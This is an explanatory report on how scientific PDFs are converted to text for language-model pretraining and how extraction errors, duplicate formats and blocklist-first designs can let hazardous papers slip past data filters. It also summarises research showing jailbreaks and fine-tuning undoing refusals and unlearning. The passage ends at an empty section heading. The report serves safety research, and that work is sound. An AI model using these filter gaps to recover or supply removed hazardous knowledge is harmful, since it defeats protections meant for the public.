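# Scientific PDFs and scanned papers in pretraining data filtered for hazardous knowledge

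## Background: PDFs, text extraction and hazard filters

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a language model first learns. Most of this text comes from the public web, and the largest corpora contain trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers delete duplicates, reduce the amount of harmful content and sometimes remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge before training. A hazard filter is a procedure that removes documents about dangerous subjects, such as weapons-relevant biology.

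Much technical writing reaches the corpus as PDF files. Software has to turn each PDF into plain text before a language model can train on it, and this step, called extraction, introduces errors. How much these errors matter for hazard filtering depends on how much science arrives as PDFs, whether hazard filters run before or after extraction, and how much the errors weaken a filter that works on the extracted text.

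### Why remove the knowledge at all

If a developer leaves the corpus alone and trains the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, the hazardous knowledge stays in the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe the poor record of such after-the-fact measures. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) overcome refusal training. "Unlearning" methods, which try to erase a capability from a trained model, fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Companies that keep their models behind an interface can also screen inputs and outputs, but people have found jailbreaks that get past those screens with little effort.

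The problem is sharpest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them and developers cannot recall them. To test filtering as a remedy, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. They filtered out proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is related to a hazard but safe to test with because it is not itself dangerous. They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. General abilities showed no visible damage. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands. They suspect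 that an attacker would have more trouble getting good training data than running more steps. The proxy dataset and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford got a similar result using medicine as a stand-in for a hazard. When they filtered out whole medical documents, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, it was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. The gap widened as the models grew. Combining filtering with other training methods may work better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the corpus and also interleaved ordinary training with steps that push the model away from the unwanted text. At one billion parameters,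 an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning to reverse the effect as after filtering alone.

Filtering has two limits that seem well established. First, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the models answered. Second, filtering works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text can make a model harder to train to refuse toxic requests, although Rathi and Radford found that, in medicine, refusal training worked better on their token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues guess that filtering works better on knowledge because a precise technical fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness anywhere. If they are right, missing a few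 papers would undermine a filter more than missing a few insults.

### What a PDF stores

The PDF format began as a way to specify how a document should look on printed paper, and its internals still reflect that. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), in *olmOCR*, show how a PDF stores part of their own paper's title. The opening letter "o" is one entry, with a position on the page (70.9 across, 709.5 up), a bold font and a size of about 24.8. The next letter is a separate entry, at 86.5 across. The entries do not mark the letters as a word or the word as part of a title, and the format does not reliably record the reading order of the text blocks on a page.

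A web page is much easier to work with. Its HTML code is a tree of labelled parts, so software can find the headings and paragraphs. A PDF, as Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) puts it, is a set of drawing commands: put this character here, draw that line there, paint an image. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and *FinePDFs* is its account of building a corpus out of PDFs from the web.)

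The text an extractor can recover from those commands depends on where the file came from. A born-digital PDF is made by software such as a word processor or typesetting program. It normally stores its characters as text, so an extractor can read them directly and only has to work out their order. Poznanski and colleagues consider most PDFs to be born-digital. A scanned PDF contains pictures of paper pages. The drawing commands for a page may be a single instruction to paint an image, with no characters anywhere in the file, and the only way to get text is optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image.

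Many scans also carry an old text layer. A library that digitised a journal, for example, may have run the OCR software of the day and stored the output as invisible characters behind each page image so that readers could search the file. Readers see only the image, so OCR errors do not show on screen, but an extractor that takes the stored characters will include those errors. An automated pipeline that simply checks for stored text will also misclassify the file as born-digital.

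### One paper from crawl to corpus

In an invented example, a university library has scanned a 1986 paper on keeping tulip bulbs over the winter and put it on its website. *FinePDFs* gives counts for most of the steps such a paper would go through.

Many PDFs are lost at the first step, downloading. Common Crawl, the public web archive that Hugging Face used, cuts off files above a size limit, which was one megabyte until April 2025 and has been five megabytes since. Page images are large, so scanned papers can easily exceed it. In one 2023 crawl, 25.6% of the PDFs were incomplete, compared with about 2% of the HTML pages. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million cut-off files again from their original addresses and retrieved 162 million, of which 137 million passed a file type check. More of the links were dead in older crawls. The tulip paper could easily be lost at this step, before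 anyone has judged its contents.

If the tulip paper survives, the next step is to extract its text. Hugging Face had 1.29 billion PDFs after discarding exact copies and corrupt files, and it trained a small classifier to decide which of them needed OCR. About 369 million went to OCR, and 918 million went to a program that reads stored characters and needs less computing power. The number sent to OCR is probably higher than the number of scans, because Hugging Face tuned the classifier to miss as few scans as its budget allowed. By the project's own counts, roughly 14% of the files sent to OCR then failed, compared with 1% of the others. If extraction succeeds, the tulip paper is now plain text.

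Next, software identifies each document's language. Hugging Face's tool struggled on pages full of tables or symbols, so Hugging Face set those pages aside before running it. The English set contained 583 million documents. The next step is deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical documents. Deleting exact copies left 364 million. A quality filter then scores each text. Hugging Face used a light one, aimed at spam files disguised as free books, which left 313 million. Removing near-duplicates reduced the total to 207 million.

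A developer with a hazard filter might apply it at about this point. *FinePDFs* describes no such step, and the tulip paper would pass the filter anyway.

In the last stage, mixing, the developer decides how much of each source the model will train on. Hugging Face tried blends with 10%, 25% or 50% PDF text. Many developers also finish pretraining with annealing, or mid-training, a shorter stage with a larger share of high-quality and specialist text. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, followed 500 billion tokens of web text with 50 billion tokens in which academic sources made up about 30%. A scientific paper is more likely to be included in the annealing data than in the general web text.

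Developers differ in which of these steps they use and in what order. Hugging Face removed exact copies before the quality filter, because doing so takes little compute, and near-duplicates after it, in the hope of keeping more documents. O'Brien and colleagues added their hazard filter to a web corpus that others had already extracted, deduplicated and filtered for quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, but the details are hard to check. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several large developers had made public by 2025 and found no precise account of what they had removed, how they had removed it, or how well it had worked.

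### How a hazard filter decides

The simplest hazard filter is a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence in a document triggers removal or further review. It is fast because searching text for fixed strings takes little computation, but it is crude. A classifier is a model that scores each text for belonging to a category, in this case hazardous text. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it. The two methods work well together, as in the filter that O'Brien and colleagues published, where a blocklist picks out suspicious documents and a classifier then reviews them.

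Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about tulips, and 100 of the 10,000 documents in the corpus are about growing them. A blocklist with the words "tulip" and "bulb" flags 400 documents, including 98 of those 100. Many of the other 302 are about light bulbs. The developer then runs a classifier over the 400 flagged documents.

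| Filter | Documents flagged | Of these, about tulips | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 400 | 98 | 98% | 24.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier, threshold 0.5 | 120 | 90 | 90% | 75% |
| Blocklist, then classifier, threshold 0.1 | 190 | 95 | 95% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches five more tulip documents but also removes 65 more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says developers inevitably either keep some dangerous text or lose some useful text. Rathi and Radford are less concerned. In their experiments, even a weak classifier worked well once they lowered the threshold, provided they trained the model with enough computing power.

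Changing the classifier's threshold cannot recover the two tulip documents that the blocklist missed, because the classifier never receives them. In a two-stage filter of this kind, the blocklist sets the upper limit on recall, so anything that stops a word from matching can lower recall in a way the classifier cannot correct.

All these figures also assume that somebody knows which 100 documents are the right ones. This is easy for tulips but harder for real hazards because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, whether a text is harmful depends on its context. A published recall figure is therefore only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it.

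### Counting the errors in a garbled sentence

Character error rate and word error rate measure extraction quality. Character error rate is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the extracted text, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. Word error rate is the same calculation with words instead of characters.

Suppose the tulip paper contains the sentence "The tulip bulbs need cold soil", and OCR turns it into "The tu1ip bul bs need cod soil". The output has a digit 1 in place of the "l" in "tulip", an extra space inside "bulbs" and a missing "l" in "cold". The correct sentence has 30 characters, counting spaces, so these three errors make a character error rate of 10%.

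The word error rate is far higher. Three of the six words are wrong and the stray space has added a seventh, which makes four errors against six words, or 67%. With enough stray spaces, the rate can exceed 100%. The gap between the two rates is wider when errors are spread over many words than when they are concentrated in one.

Neither rate reflects which words contain the errors. A search for "tulip" and "bulb" finds neither word in the garbled sentence above. If the same three errors had been in "The", "need" and "soil", the search would have found both words, though the two rates could have been unchanged.

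## How PDFs are converted to text, and the errors this makes

The errors in a paper's plain text depend largely on which extractor produced it. Some extractors copy the characters stored in the file, some work out the page layout first, and some transcribe an image of the page. Transcribing images usually gives the best text, but it needs expensive hardware, and Hugging Face could afford it for only part of its collection.

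### Copying the stored characters

A direct parser, such as PyMuPDF or pdfminer, collects the characters in a PDF along with their positions and font sizes, then uses rules of thumb to rebuild the text. It treats characters that sit close together as a word, a wider gap as a space, large type as probably a heading, and blocks that line up under one another as probably a column.

Extracting the text already embedded in a PDF is very fast and runs on an ordinary processor, but it can recover text from a scan only if the file has an existing text layer. On born-digital files, the parser uses rules of thumb to interpret spacing, and these can fail. Wide letter spacing can split a word, tight spacing can join two, and a narrow gap between columns can make the parser read straight across both. The character codes in a PDF font also need not match standard letters, and if the file lacks the table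 that translates them, a page that looks perfect on screen comes out as gibberish. Hugging Face also found files that had a tab, a carriage return and a non-breaking space in place of an ordinary space, and never found out why.

### Working out the layout first

A layout pipeline finds the parts of the page before it assembles the text. In Docling, an open-source tool from IBM Research, a small machine-learning model identifies blocks such as paragraphs, tables and captions. The program then assigns the stored characters to the blocks they fall in, passes tables and figures to specialised components, and combines the results. MinerU, another open-source tool, works similarly.

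Hugging Face compared seven parsers by training small language models on the output of each, and the models trained on Docling's text did best. Docling took about 2.5 seconds a page, so the team compressed Docling's layout model, which cut the time to 1.39 seconds. For anyone with less computing power, the team recommends PyMuPDF4LLM, which is almost eight times faster than the compressed Docling and nearly as good.

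In a pipeline that converts PDFs to text, a missed block or a wrong label can affect every later step and is hard to correct across components, according to the survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face lists fragmented words and wrong reading order as the remaining weaknesses of these tools. When a pipeline relies on the characters stored in the PDF, as Docling did in Hugging Face's set-up, any errors in that text layer pass into the output unchanged.

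### Files that carry their own structure

Both methods reconstruct structure that some PDFs already contain. A tagged PDF has a hidden outline that labels its headings, paragraphs and table cells, mainly for screen readers. Tags can also record reading order, language, table structure and image descriptions, according to an FAQ from the PDF Association, the format's industry body. The association's *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026) objects to Hugging Face's description of PDF extraction as a "nightmare". The association grants that the word may be fair for scans, but complains that Hugging Face overlooked tags, metadata, embedded files and annotations, all of which could help a language model.

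The association is right that the structure exists, but it is less clear how far an extractor could rely on it. Doubrov (2025), in *Tagged PDF in the Wild*, analysed about 15 million PDFs from the web. Around half had tags, and the share is growing, but only 44% of the tagged files fully followed the standard's rules for nesting tags. Doubrov also compared table tags with the tables that Docling detected in a selected set of files. Docling found 57% of the tagged tables, plus nearly 400,000 that had no tag. Docling's errors explain some of the disagreement. In a manual check of 500 tables, it was right about 77% and wrong about 13%, and the rest were impossible to judge, for example because it is unclear whether a table of contents counts as a table. Scans have no tags unless OCR software added them, so tags help least with the files that are hardest to extract.

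### Transcribing a picture of the page

The newest extractors turn each page into an image and give it to a vision-language model, which writes out the text. An encoder converts the image into a series of numerical tokens. A language model then produces the text one token at a time, choosing each based on the image and the text so far. A single model can handle columns, equations and tables this way.

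Hugging Face rates this method best for reading order, tables and mathematics. Its main drawback is that the model sometimes outputs names, tables or whole pages that are not in the original, and these errors are hard to detect. The model can also get stuck repeating a word or a line until it reaches its length limit. Hugging Face used RolmOCR, a model from Reducto AI, and added a check that cuts these loops short, which raised the speed from 4.1 to 5.17 pages a second.

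The speeds in this table are Hugging Face's, and the times for a billion pages follow from them.

| Method | Example | Speed | Time for a billion pages | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct parsing | pypdfium2 | 0.0043 seconds a page | 1,200 processor-hours | Nothing from scans without a text layer; muddled columns and tables |
| Layout pipeline | Docling, compressed | 1.39 seconds a page | 386,000 processor-hours | Broken words; wrong reading order |
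| Page-image transcription | RolmOCR | 5.17 pages a second | 54,000 GPU-hours | Loops; invented text |

A GPU (the specialised chip that runs large models) costs far more to rent than an ordinary processor, so the hours are not directly comparable. Poznanski and colleagues assumed a price of $2.69 an hour for an H100, a high-end GPU, in early 2025. At that price, 54,000 GPU-hours cost about $145,000. They estimated that their own model, olmOCR, costs $190 per million pages including retries, which is in the same range. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, would have cost $6,240 per million pages even at the bulk rate.

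### How FinePDFs divides the work

Running RolmOCR on every PDF would have taken far more GPU time than Hugging Face had, so the team used its small classifier to send likely scans to RolmOCR and the other PDFs to Docling.

The classifier uses features from eight random pages and from the document as a whole. Its makers labelled 1,620 PDFs, of which 227 needed OCR, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. On the test files it reached an F1 score of 0.71 for the OCR class, slightly better than the 0.67 of MinerU's detector. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. For example, a classifier that found 90% of the files needing OCR would score 0.71 if about 41% of the files it flagged didn't need it. The test set would have held only about 45 files that needed OCR, so the score is rough.

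A false alarm sends a clean born-digital file to OCR, which wastes GPU time and may add invented text. A missed scan goes to Docling, so even a corpus that uses modern OCR can have missing text, or garbled text from decades-old software. Hugging Face sent 29% of its files to OCR, whereas Doubrov found that about 12% of web PDFs contain only images. False alarms, which Hugging Face accepted to miss fewer scans, probably explain part of the difference. Scans with an old text layer may explain some of the rest, since Doubrov's definition seems to exclude them.

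Running OCR on only the selected files still saved a lot of compute. An earlier collection of web PDFs averaged about 13 pages a file. If the files in FinePDFs are similar in length, OCR on the selected files took roughly 260,000 GPU-hours, and OCR on all of them would have taken more than 900,000.

### How olmOCR works

The Allen Institute for AI has published the data, code and weights of olmOCR, a model that converts PDF pages to text. Poznanski and colleagues took about 260,000 pages from more than 100,000 PDFs, used GPT-4o to transcribe them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the transcriptions. Most of the pages came from PDFs sampled from the web, an estimated 60% of which were academic, and the rest came from scanned public-domain books.

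A model trained this way can also learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes. On average, 87.5% of olmOCR's words matched GPT-4o's. When the team ran GPT-4o again on the same pages, only 95.4% of the words matched the first run. Some of the mismatches may be harmless differences in order or formatting, but the output of such a model can vary between runs, so the same paper can enter two corpora as slightly different texts.

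When GPT-4o received only the page image, it tended to complete unfinished sentences and to make up longer passages where the image was unclear. Poznanski and colleagues reduced this by adding the PDF's stored text blocks and their positions to the prompt, a technique they call document-anchoring. This does not help with scans that have no text layer. If olmOCR repeatedly fails to convert a page, it falls back on plain parsing, so one document can contain errors from both methods.

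To measure the results, the team built olmOCR-Bench, a set of about 1,400 difficult pages with pass/fail tests. A test might check that a given phrase appears, that a page number does not, that one sentence comes before another, or that a table cell sits next to the correct neighbour. Other tests check equations and look for long repetitions. Many other benchmarks use edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the output into a reference text. *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) argues that edit distance often penalises the wrong things. For example, a figure caption can reasonably come before or after the paragraph beside it, but edit distance penalises whichever position differs from the reference. It can also give partial credit to output that puts the caption in the middle of the paragraph. Pass/fail tests check only selected points and, as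 *Falcon Perception* (2026) notes, do not measure the quality of the full output.

The olmOCR 2 team used such tests, which programmers call unit tests, to train the model. They took pages that are hard to transcribe and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rebuild each one as a web page. A web page's code contains its exact text, so a program could write the tests automatically. This produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, at about 12 cents a page. Claude's mistakes in copying the originals did no harm, because olmOCR was trained on images of the rebuilt pages. It transcribed each image 28 times, and each attempt earned a reward equal to the share of tests it passed. Reinforcement learning then made output that earned high rewards more likely.

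The score on olmOCR-Bench rose from 68.2 for the first release to 82.4 for olmOCR 2. Most of the gain came from ordinary engineering, such as better sampling settings, a corrected prompt, larger images and a newer base model, which raised the score to 78.5. The rewards, the new pages and the averaging of six trained models together added the last 3.9 points. They helped most with tables, which rose from 72.9 to 84.9, while old scans improved only from 43.9 to 47.7.

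Because of a bug, the first model had never trained on blank pages, and it made up text when given one. The team fixed the bug and retrained the model, but the overall benchmark score did not change, so a model can evidently do well on this benchmark and still invent text for blank pages.

### The best scores of 2026

OCR looks nearly solved on the most widely used benchmark, OmniDocBench v1.6. The benchmark has 1,651 pages, and *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its overall score averages the results for text, formulas and tables. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) puts TeleOCR first with 96.87 out of 100 and Xiaomi's own model just behind with 96.83. OvisOCR3 reached 96.74 in October, according to *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026). Most of these figures come from the models' developers.

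*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports much lower scores on a newer benchmark, PureDocBench. Its 1,475 pages are freshly generated, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Each page comes in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" version, such as a phone photograph of a print. The best of 58 models, GLM-5.3-Flash, averaged 79.69 across the three versions, and the mean was 63.84. TeleOCR scored 87.16 on clean pages but 69.08 on real ones, and olmOCR 2 fell from 69.36 to 56.10.

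PureDocBench covers documents such as invoices, contracts and medical records, so its scores do not transfer directly to scientific papers. The closest match to the 1986 tulip paper is the "old scans" category of olmOCR-Bench, where models score poorly. *Falcon Perception* lists DeepSeek OCR v2 at 78.8 overall and 33.7 on old scans. On IDP Leaderboard's *OlmOCR Bench*, the top model, Nanonets OCR-3, scores 87.4 overall and 49.6 on old scans. A single mistake in a phrase can be enough to fail a test, so these scores do not mean that half the words are wrong. Still, OCR has improved much less on old scans than on other documents, and older scientific literature often exists only as old scans.

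### Five kinds of error

For a hazard filter, the kind of error matters more than the overall score. Suppose the left column of a page contains "Tulip bulbs need cold soil" and the right column contains "Dahlias hate wet ground".

| Kind of error | What the extractor might produce |
|---|---|
| Wrong characters | Tu1ip bulbs necd cold soil |
| Broken or joined words | Tul ip bulbsneed cold soil |
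| Wrong reading order | Tulip bulbs Dahlias hate need cold soil wet ground |
| Omitted content | Tulip bulbs need soil |
| Invented content | Tulip bulbs need cold soil and a little bone meal |

Wrong characters come from OCR, old text layers and faulty font codes. At worst, the text is illegible, as in Hugging Face's example "7*/3./ +*/ 6- 4603". This type of error also includes real but mistaken words, such as "turnip" for "tulip", because the extractor misread a word that was on the page.

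Broken and joined words are typical errors of methods that copy a PDF's stored characters, because the extractor has to infer where the spaces go. Hugging Face gives the example "A t t h e S how", in which only the spacing is wrong.

If a converter extracts text in the wrong order, the sentences can stop making sense even when every word is correct. Two-column pages, which are common in scientific journals, are the typical example. Footnotes and captions can also end up in the middle of a paragraph.

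Omissions range from a single word to a whole file. On one page of PureDocBench, a model called Logics-Parsing-v2 left out the label "Social" and the 25% beside it but kept the neighbouring labels. Hugging Face deliberately strips out repeated headers and footers, and olmOCR-Bench scores a model higher for leaving them out. If a journal prints a paper's title at the top of every page, stripping headers removes those repetitions.

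Invented content is text that does not appear on the page. Hugging Face found that RolmOCR produced fluent prose for some pages that were blank or mostly graphics. For a page containing only decorative handwriting, it wrote several paragraphs about a "network of connections" and its importance for modern society. This affected about 0.1% of pages. Because the invented passages all began with the word "The", Hugging Face only had to check pages whose text started that way. It used a second vision-language model to identify which of these were blank or mostly graphics, and dropped them. This method would not catch a made-up ending to a half-legible sentence or an invented row in a table.

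Hugging Face's data also give a rough idea of how common visible damage is. The team trained a small model to grade extracted text from 0 (some garbage present) to 3 (clean), with 2 for minor faults such as stray spaces. About 64% of the documents scored below 2.5. The model graded only the opening of each document, or for longer ones took the better grade of the opening and the ending, so it could miss damage in the middle. But the scale is strict, since one patch of garbage in an otherwise perfect text earns a zero.

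### Errors that are hard to notice

Classical OCR software identifies letters mainly by their shapes. Where the print is faint, it outputs the closest match, so "tulip" can become "tu1ip" or "tuhp". Readers and spell-checkers can detect these errors.

A vision-language model also uses what text is likely to come next. In a paper about bulbs, a smudged word that starts with "tul" is almost certainly "tulip", and the model will usually output it correctly. This is a large part of why modern OCR produces fewer garbled words. But when the model guesses wrong, it tends to output an ordinary word or a plausible number. "Store at 5 degrees" might become "store at 8 degrees", which still reads normally. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows examples of such wrong figures, even on clean pages. The evidence that errors have shifted from garbled words to plausible ones is mostly examples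 like these, plus an understanding of how the models work. Benchmark scores can't confirm the shift, because edit distance counts both "turnip" and "tu1ip" as errors but doesn't record which one a reader would notice.

Automatic quality checks also miss fluent errors. A grader like Hugging Face's checks for random symbols and broken spacing, and RolmOCR's essay on the network of connections contains neither. Li and colleagues define OCR as faithful transcription, meaning that a reader should be able to verify everything in the output against the image. Fluent errors can only be found by making that comparison, but a pretraining corpus normally keeps the text without the image.

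## How much scientific text arrives as PDFs

PDFs make up less than 1% of the files in a web crawl, but they can supply more than 10% of a model's training tokens. They can also supply about half of its scientific tokens, or nearly all of them if only research papers count as scientific text.

A hypothetical crawl shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a crawler collects 994 web pages of 800 tokens each and six PDFs of 10,000 tokens each. PDFs are 0.6% of the files but 7% of the tokens. If three of the PDFs and 20 of the web pages are about plant science, PDFs supply 30,000 of the 46,000 plant science tokens, or 65%. If the developer also has one of those three papers in another format, PDFs are the only source of 20,000 tokens, or 43% of the plant science. A filter meant to remove plant science that failed on every PDF would fail on only 0.6% of the files but leave most of the plant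 science in the corpus.

### Counting files

Hugging Face estimates that PDFs make up about 0.6% of the files in recent Common Crawl snapshots. Complete PDFs make up a smaller share because Common Crawl's size limit cuts many PDFs off.

Over many years of crawls, even this small share adds up to a lot of text. Hugging Face discarded about two-thirds of its initial collection and still ended up with more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. PDFs are also long, with a median of about 5,300 characters, roughly twice that of the other corpora Hugging Face compared. The longest 5% each have more than about 68,000 characters, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 for the longest 5% in the other corpora.

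Hugging Face sent 29% of files to OCR. This figure is not specific to science and probably overstates the share of scans. OCR failed far more often than parsing, so these files account for 85% of extraction failures but only 26% of the files that yielded text. If older papers are mostly scans, extraction loses a larger share of them than of recent papers.

Most of these PDFs are probably not science. Hugging Face listed the 100 websites that contribute most to the collection. The English list has many general file-hosting services, along with government and legal sites, and one of the largest sources is a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records. The list also has a substantial number of scientific sources, including arXiv (a free archive of research papers) and the publishers APS, Copernicus and MDPI. Hugging Face gives no breakdown by topic, so the 3 trillion tokens are an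 upper limit on the science in the collection.

A strict quality filter could lower the amount of science further. For a smaller edition called FinePDFs-EDU, Hugging Face kept the top-scoring 10% of documents in each language. Under the scoring instructions, documents gain points for material suited to grade-school teaching but not for concepts too advanced for it, so the edition probably contains few research papers. It did very well on Hugging Face's tests, but the team says those tests do not cover graduate-level knowledge.

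### Counting training tokens

The most detailed figures on training tokens come from Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The main pretraining stage used Dolma 3 Mix, a blend of 5.93 trillion tokens that *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) breaks down by source.

| Source | Original format | Tokens (billions) | Share |
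|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| olmOCR science PDFs | PDF | 805 | 13.6% |
| Stack-Edu | Computer code | 409 | 6.9% |
| FineMath | Web pages with mathematics | 152 | 2.6% |
| arXiv | LaTeX | 50.8 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Wiki pages | 2.5 | 0.04% |

The length of PDFs explains much of the gap between 0.6% and 13.6%. In the collection the institute drew this blend from, PDFs were 1% of the documents and 10.4% of the tokens. The average PDF had about 9,600 tokens, more than eleven times as many as the average web page, and PDFs with over 8,000 tokens held about two-thirds of the PDF text. The institute then favoured PDFs when it chose the blend. Dolma 3 Mix has 83% as many PDF tokens as the collection, compared with 55% as many tokens from web pages.

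The institute also collected papers with its own crawler instead of taking PDFs from Common Crawl. The crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories, followed websites' rules on crawling and did not bypass paywalls. It found 238 million different PDFs. After the team dropped non-English and spam files and extracted the text, 160 million remained. Removing near-duplicates and documents with sensitive personal information left 148 million. A final set of rules cut the total to 108 million by removing several kinds of documents, including those that were more than 30% tables or contained more than 20% numbers, so some papers consisting mainly of data were left out of training.

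Ettinger and colleagues used olmOCR on born-digital PDFs as well as scans. They excluded any document in which olmOCR fell back on plain parsing for more than one page in 250. Nearly all of the 805 billion PDF tokens are therefore OCR output. A corpus can contain few scans and still consist largely of OCR text if its developer runs OCR on every PDF.

The PDF share changes again later in training. In Olmo 3's mid-training stage, which used 100 billion tokens, PDFs supplied only 5%. Synthetic material, such as mathematics problems and question-and-answer pairs, made up much of the mix. By contrast, about 30% of O'Brien and colleagues' annealing data was academic text. Olmo 3 then had a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to train it on long inputs. The institute relied on its long PDFs for this stage because they were the largest openly available collection of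 long documents. PDFs can therefore matter much more or much less in one stage than a single figure for the whole corpus suggests.

### The PDF share of the science

Two sources in Dolma 3 Mix, the science PDFs and arXiv, consist mainly of papers and similar documents. PDFs supply 94% of their combined tokens, or 80% if FineMath is included. Both percentages overstate the PDF share of all scientific text, because they leave out the scientific pages among the 4.5 trillion tokens of ordinary web text and count every document in the "science PDFs" source as science.

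*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the institute's work on choosing the blend, reports how many tokens a topic classifier assigned to each subject, both for the PDFs and for DCLM, a filtered corpus of web pages. The classifier placed only 43% of the PDF tokens under "Science and Technology". Another 14% went to education and jobs, 11% to health, and 6% to finance and business. The rest covers other subjects, including law, software, religion and a little travel.

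These labels classify documents by subject, not type. A clinical trial may be labeled as health and a computer science paper as software development, so the source contains more academic writing than the 43% suggests. Science and health together make up 53%, and a biology hazard filter would need to cover both because relevant papers could fall under either.

DCLM has almost as much text under its science label as the PDFs do, 427 billion tokens against 424 billion, but science is a much smaller share of DCLM, about 9%. Chen and colleagues also list the 58.6 billion tokens of peS2o, an older collection of papers whose full texts other researchers had parsed from PDFs. If peS2o counts as PDF text, the PDF share of the science text depends on the definition as follows.

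| What counts as science | From PDFs (billions of tokens) | From other formats (billions of tokens) | PDF share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science PDFs and arXiv in Dolma 3 Mix | 805 | 51 | 94% |
| The same plus FineMath | 805 | 203 | 80% |
| PDFs and web pages labelled science, plus peS2o, arXiv and FineMath | 483 | 482 | 50% |
| The same plus PDFs and web pages labelled health | 591 | 876 | 40% |

The last two rows are rough, and they describe the text available for mixing rather than a blend that a model trained on. Some papers in peS2o are probably also among the newer PDFs, and some FineMath pages may also be in DCLM. The web pages are a bigger problem, since a page labelled science may be a news story or homework help, and many health pages presumably give advice to patients. For research-level science, the PDF share is probably well above 50%, but this is inferred from the kinds of document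 involved, and nobody seems to have measured it.

Developers can use sources out of proportion to their size. Chen and colleagues trained many small models on different blends and used the results to predict which blend would do best on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and general questions. In a proportional blend, PDFs labelled science would have supplied 6.8% of the tokens. Two versions of the method reduced this to 3.0% and 1.5%, and raised arXiv from 0.3% to 3.7% and 2.3% respectively. Both blends scored about 12% better than the proportional one in tests with one-billion-parameter models. These blends were experimental, and the blend used for Olmo 3 increased the overall PDF share. Still, a developer who chooses a blend by its benchmark scores could end up with a lot of science from LaTeX and very little from PDFs, without making any decision about hazards.

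### Papers in cleaner formats

Some papers reach a corpus without any PDF conversion. PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine, supplies many articles as XML, a format that labels the title, sections and captions. For many papers, arXiv holds the LaTeX source, the typesetting code from which authors produce their PDFs. Ettinger and colleagues used the LaTeX mainly because it preserves mathematical notation. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) note in *Common Corpus* that The Pile, an earlier open training corpus, included papers from both archives.

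Both formats contain the text as the author or publisher entered it, so software doesn't have to guess letters or spacing. The formatting commands in a LaTeX file normally leave the spelling of words intact. If a developer took every paper from sources like these, extraction errors would hardly matter for hazard filtering.

Neither archive covers all of science, however. PubMed Central is limited to biomedicine and the life sciences, and arXiv is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science. The arXiv collection available for Dolma 3 Mix had 21.4 billion tokens and ended in April 2023, while the PDF collection had 972 billion and ran to December 2024.

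Journal websites are a third route. Many publishers put the full text of open-access papers on a web page, where a crawler can collect it as HTML. But often the page has only the abstract, and the paper is in a linked PDF or behind a paywall. Langlais and colleagues observe that general crawls mostly retrieve HTML pages such as abstracts, whereas they concentrated on large collections of PDFs. They checked their corpus against the 1,000 most common domains in FineWeb, a large corpus of web pages, and found that fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. This is consistent with PDFs containing a lot of text that ordinary crawls miss, but it is weak evidence about scientific text because their corpus also includes old newspapers, court documents and computer code.

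A paper can also enter a corpus in two formats. arXiv is one of the main English sources in Hugging Face's PDF collection, so a developer who combined that collection with arXiv's LaTeX files would have many papers twice. Deduplication may not catch the second copy, because the LaTeX and the extracted PDF text can differ substantially, especially in papers full of formulas. Ettinger and colleagues describe removing duplicates among web pages and among PDFs, but they don't describe comparing the two sets. A hazard filter that removed the clean LaTeX copy of a paper but missed the garbled PDF copy would leave the paper's contents in the corpus.

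### PDFs that somebody else converted

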